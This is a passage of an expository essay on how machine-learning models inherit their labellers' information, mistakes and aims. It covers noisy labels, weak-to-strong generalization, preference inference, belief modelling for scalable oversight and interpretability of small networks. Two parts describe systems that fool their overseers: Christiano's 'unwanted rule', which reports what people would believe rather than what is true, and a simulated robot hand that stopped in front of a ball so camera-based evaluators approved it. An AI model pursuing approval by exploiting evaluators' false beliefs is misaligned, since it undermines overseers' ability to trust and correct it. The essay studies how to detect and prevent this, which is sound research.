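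The blindfolded players took more steps, so their network might have done better only because it had more data. To check this, Zisselman and colleagues ran a smaller version of the maze experiment in which they equalised the number of steps by giving the other network more than twice as many demonstrations. It still did badly on new mazes.

The learner had all the information the labeller used, so confounding can't explain the result. A player who sees the whole maze finds a route from a picture, and a network trained on 200 mazes can apparently copy that player by memorising routes instead of learning to find them. A player who can see only a few squares follows a method that also works in other mazes, such as trying a corridor and turning back at a dead end.

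Zisselman and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far the learner falls short of the best possible performance, averaged over tasks. One term in it grows in proportion to

√(I / m)

where m is the number of different tasks in the demonstrations and I is the mutual information between the task and whatever the demonstrator bases her actions on, a measure of how much her behaviour can depend on the particular task. Cutting I to a quarter reduces this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. Another term grows if the blindfold makes the demonstrator choose worse actions. The proof assumes a finite set of actions, so it covers the games but not the robot arm, which moves continuously.

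The robot had to push pegs of various shapes into matching holes. Blindfolded demonstrators controlled the arm while watching its camera images, which were masked to hide the hole's shape. In one comparison, the robot trained on a square and a star and was then tested on two new shapes. Zisselman and colleagues also tried a cruder blindfold that added random noise to the whole image.

| What the demonstrators saw | Their own success rate | Robot: square | Robot: star | Robot: plus (new) | Robot: ellipse (new) |
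|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Masking greatly improves the robot's performance, including on the shapes it trained on. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that demonstrators who couldn't rely on sight had to compensate for small errors, and that the robot learned to do so too. Masking also makes more work for the demonstrators, whose average attempt took between 74 and 194 steps depending on the shape, compared with 61 to 97 without the mask. Someone also has to design a suitable mask for each kind of task. Under heavy noise, the demonstrators often failed, and the robot learned little of use from them.

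Blindfolding the demonstrators also changes what a robot can learn from them. The robot learned the habits of someone feeling her way, which were easier to learn and more widely useful than the skill of looking at a hole and turning the peg to fit. These demonstrators could make up for the missing information by trying again until the peg went in, but a doctor who labels scans cannot retry. If the hospital stopped her from examining patients and she referred everyone with a shadow and nobody else, a program could match her on every scan, but both would send home the same 100 of the 500 patients with a lump.

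## Labellers' mistakes and the aims behind their labels

The doctor who feels for lumps has information that the program copying her lacks. Labellers also make mistakes, and a trainer usually wants the program to copy only the correct answers. Whether it also learns the mistakes depends less on how many there are than on whether it can predict them from the input.

### Mistakes without a pattern

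Suppose the loan officer reverses one decision in ten, and that these slips have nothing to do with what is in the file. The income rule then disagrees with 10% of her labels. Take any other rule, and let d be the share of files on which it differs from the income rule. Where the two rules agree, the other rule also disagrees with 10% of her labels, and where they differ, it disagrees with 90%. Its average error is

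0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9 × d = 0.1 + 0.8d

This is above 0.1 whenever d is above zero, so the income rule still has the lowest average error. The age rule, which differs from it on 2% of the files, has an error of 11.6%. The slips have narrowed the gap between the two rules from 2 percentage points to 1.6, so the bank needs more files to tell which rule is better.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win even when most of the labels are wrong. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added α randomly labelled examples to the training data for every correctly labelled one. If there are m classes and the random labels are spread evenly over them, the chance that an example has the right label is

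1 / (1 + α) + α / (m(1 + α))

The first term is the share of deliberately correct labels, and the second is the share of random labels that happen to be right. Each wrong class gets only the second term. With ten classes and twenty random labels for each deliberately correct one, the right class has a probability of 0.143 and each wrong class has 0.095. About 86% of the labels are wrong, but the right class is still 1.5 times as common as any other. A learner trained with the logarithmic penalty does best by giving each class the probability with which it occurs among the labels. The right class therefore gets the highest probability, so the learner's top answer is correct despite the noise.

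The learner needs many similar examples to detect such a small difference. Among 21 labels for similar images, the right class leads each wrong class by one label on average, but the lead typically varies by about 2.2 in either direction, so a wrong class is often ahead. Among 2,100 labels, the average lead is 100 and the typical variation is about 22.

In the experiments, a network reached 91% accuracy on the MNIST digits with 100 random labels for every correct one. At that level, about 11 labels in every 101 were right, compared with 10.1 by pure chance. Networks reached over 85% on the CIFAR-10 photographs with ten random labels for each correct one. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the right class was among the network's top five guesses over 70% of the time with five random labels for each correct one. The noise increased the amount of data needed. To reach 90%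 on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the adjustments a network makes in response to random labels roughly cancel out, while those from correct labels add up.

They also tried less even noise, in which the wrong labels for each digit fell mostly on particular other digits. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. These networks are small and old by today's standards, but the same arithmetic applies to other networks. However, it assumes, as the experiments did, that the noise may vary with the true class but not with the image. Every 4 in the experiments was equally likely to be labelled 9, whereas a person is more likely to misread a badly written 4.

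### Mistakes that follow the input

Suppose instead that the officer makes no random mistakes but always reads weekly payslips as monthly ones, so she refuses everyone on weekly pay. If 5% of applicants are on weekly pay and half of those earn over £30,000, then 2.5% of her labels are wrong. The rule "approve anyone who earns over £30,000" has an average error of 2.5%, while "approve anyone who earns over £30,000 and is on monthly pay" has an average error of 0.

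If she had reversed 2.5% of her decisions at random, just as many labels would be wrong, but more files would fit the income rule than the rule that includes her mistake. The right answer would become less frequent for every kind of file but remain the most frequent. Because of her misreading, she instead gets every file of one kind wrong, so more files fit the rule that includes her mistake, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from a policy the bank intended.

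A model can learn habits that vary between labellers in the same way if the input reveals who the labeller was. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model of the time, on three datasets of language questions, each written mostly by a small share of its crowd workers. Adding the worker's identity to each example raised accuracy on all three, by 1.6 to 4.2 points, though one of the increases could easily have been chance. The model could also often recognise the worker from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, its scores for recognising the five most prolific workers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

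Geva and colleagues then tested the model on workers whose questions it had not seen. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy for five groups of five workers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups. To check whether these workers' questions were just harder, they moved 10% to 30% of each of the most prolific workers' questions into the training data. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which would not have happened if the questions were just harder. On the third and largest dataset, with 380 workers, accuracy hardly changed.

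These workers wrote the questions as well as the answers, so the wording of the questions reflected their habits. Someone who only labels other people's texts leaves no such trace, but the input can still identify the labeller in other ways. For example, if each branch of the bank has its own officer and its own application form, a program can learn to use the form to determine which officer's mistakes to copy.

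### Reporting the world or predicting the labeller

The misread payslips create the rival rule that worried Wentworth. For applicants on weekly pay, predicting what the officer would say fits the labels better than working out whether they can afford the repayments. The bank can correct the labels only where somebody has noticed a mistake.

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has tried to find a difference between the two methods that a trainer could detect. He describes the world as a chain of causes, X → A → B → C, which people understand through a coarser chain, X → A′ → B′ → C′. In a power station, for example, X could be the burner setting, and A, B and C the exact states of the water, steam and turbine. People think in terms of whether the water is boiling (A′), the steam pressure is high (B′) and the turbine is fast (C′). They label A′, B′ and C′ by looking at instrument readings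 Y, which depend on A, B and C. A learner with an accurate model of the detailed chain then trains on their labels.

The intended rule and the unwanted rule both do well on the training data. The intended rule uses the detailed model to work out A, B and C, then summarises them in human terms. The unwanted rule uses the same model to work out the instrument readings, then answers with what a person would conclude from them.

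A trainer might be able to tell the intended rule from the unwanted one by their causal structure. In the intended rule, the answer about the pressure depends on the steam, while in the unwanted rule it depends on what somebody would believe about the steam. The trainer could test this by, for instance, raising the pressure while the gauge is stuck. But the test is informative only if the person is mistaken about the result, and a trainer who can create such cases and knows the right answers could add them to the training data. Christiano also considers asking about imagined cases in which the labeller is wrong. Somebody would still have to label those cases, and the learner could predict what a person would say about them too, which is only slightly harder than predicting ordinary labels.

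Another test works even if nobody knows where people are wrong. In the chain, the water affects the turbine only through the steam, so for anyone who knows the state of the steam, the state of the water is no further evidence about the turbine. A program that reports people's beliefs may break this pattern. Suppose the water is boiling half of the time, the steam pressure matches the water in 90% of cases (high when it boils, low when it does not), and the turbine matches the pressure in 90% of cases. There is no pressure gauge, and people say that the pressure is high only when they see both boiling water and a fast turbine. When the pressure is really low, the turbine is fast in 10% of cases whether or not the water is boiling. When people say that the pressure is low, the turbine is fast in 18% of cases without boiling water and in none with it. If the turbine's speed also depended on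 the water in this way when the program said that the pressure was low, a trainer would have some reason to suspect that the program was reporting beliefs.

Christiano names several difficulties with this test. The pattern does not hold exactly even for the intended rule, because "the pressure is high" leaves out details of the steam that connect the water to the turbine. Someone who reasons perfectly from limited readings can also violate the pattern. For example, if a dial shows only the sum of two quantities, evidence about one should change her beliefs about the other. And the pattern may hold only in situations like those in training.

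Christiano also considers how much computation each rule needs to get the right relationship between its answers. For the intended rule, the link from water to steam is enough to explain why its answers about the two agree. The unwanted rule gets the relationship right only for readings that a real power station would produce, so it has to simulate nearly the whole station. The extra computation might be a warning sign, although he doubts that preferring faster rules will turn out to be the solution. He thought the problem with the independence test was approachable but had not solved it.

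### A weak supervisor and a stronger student

Whether learners copy their labellers' mistakes in practice is partly an experimental question. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI because they expected people to have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They used a small language model in place of the people. First, they fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the small model's labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for the student. Their measure is

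performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The share of the performance gap recovered is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In a side experiment, the supervisor classified 56.6% of photographs correctly, the student 64.2%, and a student of the same design trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or about 42%.

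The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (median) | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% for some pairs close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

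The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, although training rewarded only agreement with the supervisors' labels. Results were weakest for predicting preferences, the task closest to how companies use human comparisons.

The students did copy some mistakes. They often agreed with their supervisor on a larger share of test cases than the supervisor got right, so some of the agreement must have been on wrong answers. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 more points of the gap than training to the end, but choosing that moment requires the correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, a student trained in the ordinary way should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover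 none of the gap.

They also found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though larger students have more capacity to represent them. In a separate test with artificial mistakes, the student did better when the mistakes were hard to imitate.

Burns and colleagues improved the results on the language tasks by adding a term to the training error that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when the label disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. But the extra term helps only if the student's confident answers are right more often than the labels they contradict. A student that had already learned the loan office's age rule would become more confident in it.

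People might avoid labelling mistakes by labelling only the cases they can judge well. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this with chess, fine-tuning models on correct answers to easy puzzles. The models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

Human labellers may be a harder case than small language models. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had little practice predicting the mistakes of smaller models, while a system trained on human text gets a lot of practice predicting people. They also warn that the students had probably met many of the tasks during pretraining, which would have made the right answers easier to bring out. The photograph experiment does not address the first concern, but it partly addresses the second, because that student had seen no classification labels in pretraining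 and still outperformed its supervisor.

### Which mistakes a student inherits

Later work has tried to explain how a student can outperform its only teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a line of theory in which the student improves because it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes, and in which its gain grows with its disagreement with the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the central result in the form

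student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the difference between the student's answers and the teacher's, and ε is a remainder that vanishes in the ideal case.

A simple example shows how a student's error can equal its teacher's error minus the student's misfit, which is the average squared difference between their scores. Suppose a teacher scores applicants' ability to repay, and her average squared error is 25. Of this, 9 comes from underrating the self-employed and 16 from quirks unrelated to applicants' income or type of employment. The student can use only income and type of employment, which are enough to calculate the correct scores. If it fits the teacher's scores as closely as it can, it also underrates the self-employed, but it leaves out the quirks because it cannot represent them. Its error is therefore 9, which is the teacher's error of 25 minus the misfit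 of 16.

Suppose a second teacher has an error of only 16, all from underrating the self-employed. Her student inherits all of it, and so is less accurate than the first teacher's student, even though she is the more accurate teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows more generally that the best supervisor, and the best weighting of several supervisors, depend on which errors the student can represent. Whether an error is random or systematic therefore also depends on the learner. A student with more inputs might copy the first teacher's quirks as easily as her attitude to the self-employed.

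Other explanations are possible. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three that other researchers have offered: the student can represent more than the teacher, it trains under stronger or different constraints, or it stops training before absorbing the teacher's errors. The paper studies a student that chooses from the same set of possible rules as its teacher and trains until it fits the labels fully, to test how much depends on the number of examples the teacher labels. When the student is larger than the teacher, both that number and the student's size matter. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds for classification that agree with the early-stopping explanation, and it warns against training the student for too long. It also finds that a student is limited by how well its teacher generalises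 and how well the teacher's confidence matches its accuracy.

The gains can disappear when the data change. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies supervisors that label different kinds of examples from those they trained on. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of degraded photograph, such as blurred ones. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses a case closer to the loan office, in which a misleading feature accompanies the right answer in most examples. The share of exceptions can differ between the supervisor's training data and the examples it labels for the student. The paper's remedy is to retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, which again relies on the student's confidence being a good guide to accuracy.

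These studies explain how a student can avoid learning its teacher's mistakes, but they give limited reassurance about human mistakes, because a model pretrained on human text may learn those as easily as the truth.

### Opposite aims behind the same choices

So far, a mistake has meant a label that differs from a correct answer. For labels that express preferences, there may be no correct answer apart from what the labeller wants. To remove her mistakes, a trainer must decide which of her choices serve her aims and which are errors, and the trainer cannot tell this from her choices alone.

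Suppose a customer is choosing between two phone plans that differ only in price, one at £20 a month and the other at £30. She always takes the £30 plan. At least three explanations fit her behaviour.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| To pay less | Always takes the option that serves her aim worst | £30 plan |
| To pay more | Always takes the option that serves her aim best | £30 plan |
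| Nothing in particular | Always takes the dearer plan out of habit | £30 plan |

An assistant that accepted the first account would switch her to the £20 plan, while one that accepted the second would look for a plan at £40. Watching her choose between a thousand more pairs of plans would not show which account is right, because all three predict the same choice every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this in general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. An observer sees only her behaviour, π = p(R). For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative,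 so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Reversing both a labeller's aims and her way of pursuing them leaves her behaviour unchanged in every situation. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Adding a few instructions to reverse the signs turns a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R), so the two pairs are about equally simple. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to prefer someone's real aims to their exact opposite.

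It may even favour explanations that nobody would accept. One says that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another says that she wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds. Each needs little more than a description of her behaviour. Any explanation that fits must be nearly as long as that description, because anyone who has p and R can produce her behaviour by applying one to the other. Writing K for the length of the shortest program, and c₁ and c₂ for small fixed amounts,

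K(empty explanation) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂

The empty explanations are close to the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is much more complex. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

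The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. The proofs therefore assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. This assumption is mild, and a designer would already have to know the right answer to build a language that favours it.

If the customer says that she meant to take the cheaper plan and misread the prices, most people would believe her. But her statement is also behaviour, and it is evidence of her aims only if people assume that she usually understands her aims and describes them truthfully. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about one another's aims and errors, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be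 enough to infer the rest from data.

The modest assumption that people usually take the better of two simple options they understand rules out the fully reversed explanation, in which they always choose the opposite of what they want. Reward models already rely on something similar, since the Bradley–Terry formula gives a higher score to whichever output people choose more often. But neither assumption identifies the cases where people choose the worse option. If labellers usually prefer longer answers, somebody still has to decide whether they value length or mistake it for quality. Pretraining data includes many discussions in which people call a choice a mistake, so a pretrained model may well be able to predict how people would decide. Treating that prediction as the right way to separate aims from errors is a normative assumption, though probably a sensible one.

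### Fitting the wrong model of a person

A trainer can make the problem solvable by assuming a particular model of how people choose. Jacob Steinhardt (2018), in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, calls a model mis-specified when none of its possible settings matches how the data really arise. Such a model can predict the recorded choices well and still be wrong about the aims behind them.

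His example is an analyst who infers people's tastes from the drinks they buy but has no record of the weather. Suppose a customer strongly prefers cold drinks on warm days and hot drinks on cool days, so that she picks a cold drink over a hot one 90% of the time on warm days and 10% of the time on cool days. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the preferred drink's score is about 2.2 higher on each kind of day. If half the days are warm, she picks each drink half the time overall, so the analyst gives the two drinks equal scores, which wrongly suggests that she has no preference. Collecting more purchases without recording the weather would make the analyst more certain of this mistake.

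Suppose the café opens its terrace on warm days and the records show when it is open. The model will treat sitting on a terrace as a sign that someone likes cold drinks. It will predict sales well until the owner opens the terrace on a cold day. The weather is a confounder, like the lump that the doctor felt, but here it distorts the estimate of what customers want as well as the prediction of what they will do.

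Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions across many hypothetical situations, including ones where somebody intervenes, such as the terrace in January. The model would then have to be right about any part of a person's aims that would affect her actions in at least one of those situations. This would be a much stricter test than accuracy on the recorded data, and it would catch the mistake about the terrace. Ilya Shpitser, in a comment on the essay, doubted that hypothetical situations would get around mis-specification. The test also does not resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because the reversed explanation predicts the same actions in every situation, and the test cannot choose between two models that both predict perfectly.

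### Modelling what the labeller believed

Some mistakes come from false beliefs, which a trainer may be able to model separately from aims. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, with people judging its attempts from video. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, so people approved. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest treating approval as a judgement of what the person believed had happened. The approval is then good evidence that the person values grasping the ball, and no evidence that they value the hand stopping in front of it.

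They assume that a person judges behaviour by its features and weights each feature by how much she likes it. Her score is the sum of each feature's weight multiplied by how strong she believes the feature is. The behaviour's true value uses the same weights but the features' real strengths. If a trainer knows what she believed about each example, her scores give a set of equations for the weights.

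In one example, a person evaluates blocks of computer code, and four features matter to her. The table shows how strongly she believes each feature is present.

| Block | Security flaw | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 (has a flaw she misses) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (has a flaw she notices) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

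If she scores only the first four blocks, the column for security flaws is all zeros. The weight on flaws could then be −5 or +5 without changing any of her scores, so a trainer could end up rewarding insecure code. Scoring the fifth block determines the weight. Suppose she gives block 4 a score of 2 and block 5 a score of −3. The weight on validity must then be 2 and the weight on flaws −5. The trainer can now correct her score for block 4 from 2 to −3, because that block contains a flaw she missed. A trainer who assumed that she noticed everything would see two blocks with identical features but different scores, and the best compromise would be to score both −0.5.

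Lang and Forré prove that the trainer can recover the person's true values if the real feature list of everything the system might do is a weighted sum of feature lists she has believed at some point. In the example, she must notice at least one security flaw, but not every one. If a kind of harm never enters her beliefs, the trainer can't learn what she thinks of it from any number of labels.

This avoids the impossibility result by adding assumptions. Lang and Forré assume that the person's scores follow from her weights and beliefs by a fixed formula, which rules out a person who scores things highly because she dislikes them. Her false beliefs are then the only errors the method can correct. In the main theory, they also assume that the trainer knows the features, the beliefs and her exact scores. They acknowledge that some description of a person's beliefs always fits, since one could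 use a single feature called "goodness", but knowing how much of it was really present would mean already knowing the answer. The method is useful only if it is easier to find out what a person believed than what she wants.

Nobody has a complete list of a person's features and beliefs, so Lang and Forré also prove that a substitute is enough if it can express everything the true description can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose to build one from a large pretrained model, using its internal numbers as features. A second version of the model would represent the person's beliefs. It could be the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version that might miss what the person misses. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiments.

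The proposal needs a model that can predict what a person would wrongly believe, and the same ability makes Christiano's unwanted rule possible. In his example, the program predicts the belief and gives it as its answer. Under the proposal, the trainer would use the prediction to work out what the person meant by her label, then apply her aims to what really happened.

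## Whether the learner computes answers as the labeller does

Christiano's intended and unwanted rules give the same answers wherever the labeller is right, but reach them by different steps. Researchers can most easily study whether training on labels passes on the steps as well as the answers by using tasks where someone can write down every step of a correct process.

### Adding on a clock face

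A three-hour journey that starts at ten o'clock ends at one. Most people would work this out by adding 10 and 3 and taking away 12. This is addition modulo 12, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the total by 12. Researchers train small networks to do the same with a larger number in place of 12. The network receives two numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no indication of their size or order, and the label is the correct answer.

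In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers had learned to add numbers by placing them around a circle and rotating. The researchers confirmed this by examining the networks' parameters and activations, and by removing parts of the calculation to see what happened.

On a clock face the hours are 30° apart, so ten is at 300° clockwise from the top and three is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, or one o'clock. A network stores each number as a pair of coordinates, so it has to add the angles indirectly. Give the clock a radius of 1 and describe each hour by its height above the centre and its distance to the right of it. An hour at angle A then has the coordinates (cos A, sin A), so ten is (0.5, −0.87) and three is (0, 1). Two identities from school trigonometry give the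 coordinates of the answer:

height = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

distance right = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is one o'clock. Each term multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, so this method requires a network that can multiply its inputs together. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which controls how much each position draws on the others.

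In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a similar network with fixed attention and concluded that it used a different method, which they called the Pizza. They called the rotation method the Clock. The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the clock face. For ten and three, this is (0.25, 0.07), which is near the centre, 15° clockwise from the top. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is again one o'clock.

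Other pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The midpoint of eleven and two is also at 15°. The midpoint of six and seven is on the opposite side, at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, or one o'clock. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices, and the network only has to find which pair contains the midpoint. Averaging doesn't require multiplying the inputs together, and the remaining steps need only something like an absolute value, which a network's ordinary units can easily calculate.

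Unlike rotation, the midpoint method cannot distinguish between pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the clock. One and seven are opposite, as are two and eight, so both midpoints are at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite, but many pairs were nearly so. Their network compensated by arranging the numbers around several circles in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another. With one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three, 91.4%.

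The two methods also differ in how strongly they favour the correct answer. For a candidate answer c, with an angle θ between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

Clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| · cos(θ(a + b − c))

On the clock face, rotation gives the correct answer a score of 1 for every sum. The midpoint method gives it about 0.97 for twelve plus one but only 0.26 for ten plus three, because ten and three are further apart on the clock face. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

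Later researchers have disputed whether the networks really use different methods. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. Instead of studying units one at a time, they grouped all the units that used the same circle. Earlier work had found that a unit in the first layer after attention responds roughly in proportion to cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ′), where φ and φ′ are fixed shifts that vary from unit to unit. If the two shifts are equal, the response is

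cos φ · (cos A + cos B) − sin φ · (sin A + sin B)

The inputs enter this formula only through the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this pattern in both the Pizza network and the supposed Clock network. In each, two coordinates explained over 99% of the variation in a group of units. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks.

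*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already described both networks as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, an hour on the clock that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 must be one, four, seven or ten. An hour that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 must be one, five or nine, so only one o'clock fits both. The networks do something similar but less exact, because 59 has no divisors like the 3 and 4 that divide 12. In one group of units, a unit that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to numbers about four away, and combining several groups leaves one answer.

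At this level of description the two networks match. But Zhong and colleagues' measurements of the final scores differed greatly between them, so two networks can share an early stage of a calculation and differ later. Researchers had complete access to two tiny networks and a task with only 3,481 possible questions, and they still disagreed about whether the steps were the same. Anyone who claims that a large model has acquired a radiologist's way of reading scans would need to say how closely the steps must match.

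None of these descriptions includes the method most people use. A person labelling the data could have got 13 and subtracted 12, but the networks never compute the total of 13.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The method hardly matters for addition, since a network can learn to answer every possible question. It matters more when somebody wants to use what a model has learned for a new purpose. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which predicted the planets' positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, and his laws also applied to problems unrelated to orbits.

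Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns something like Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

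Vafa and colleagues then used an "inductive bias probe", which assumes that a model with the right concepts will use them when it has very little new data. In one of their simpler tasks, a walker starts at the first of five positions on a line and can step left, step right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at the second position. Several networks learned to predict the walker's next move from such sequences. The researchers then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the networks on 100 examples labelled this way. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

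A network that tracks the walker's position should always give the same label to two sequences that end in the same place, and should often give different labels to sequences that end in different places. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the transformer scored 0.48 on the first test and 0.68 on the second, although its top-rated next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

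The researchers found a likely reason using the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned models to reproduce the board from a list of moves, the models often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The models had apparently kept the information they needed to predict moves and lost distinctions that didn't affect those predictions.

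For the planets, the state that matters under Newton's laws consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After fine-tuning on small sets of labels based on this state, the transformer gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

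F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out what law the model's predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

which leaves out both the distance and the other mass. When they gave a comparison model the true state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law on all five samples.

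This is good evidence that the transformer had not learned Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it failed to match the process behind its training data. According to the paper's appendix, Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any moment without calculating a force. A learner that copied those steps perfectly might still have trouble predicting forces.

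### Building in the right restriction

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the original transformer had lacked three simple biases, one of which was spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol with a random starting representation, so neighbouring bins began as unrelated as distant ones. After training, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these representations explained only 86% of its variation. A model that represents positions this imprecisely would struggle to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

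In experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues measured how the blurring depends on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D. The unexplained share of the variation was roughly

0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the map about 2.5 times worse, while doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times better. Using fewer bins reduces the problem, and giving the model coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids it.

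Ordinary numbers cause a different problem, which the second bias, stability, addresses. The model's small errors become part of its next input and grow, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training to teach the model to handle imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, models using ordinary numbers predicted better than those using bins, whatever the amount of data.

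These two changes improved the predictions, but they produced a model of ellipses. To get Newton's law, Liu and colleagues also needed temporal locality, which they imposed by letting the model see only the last two positions. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

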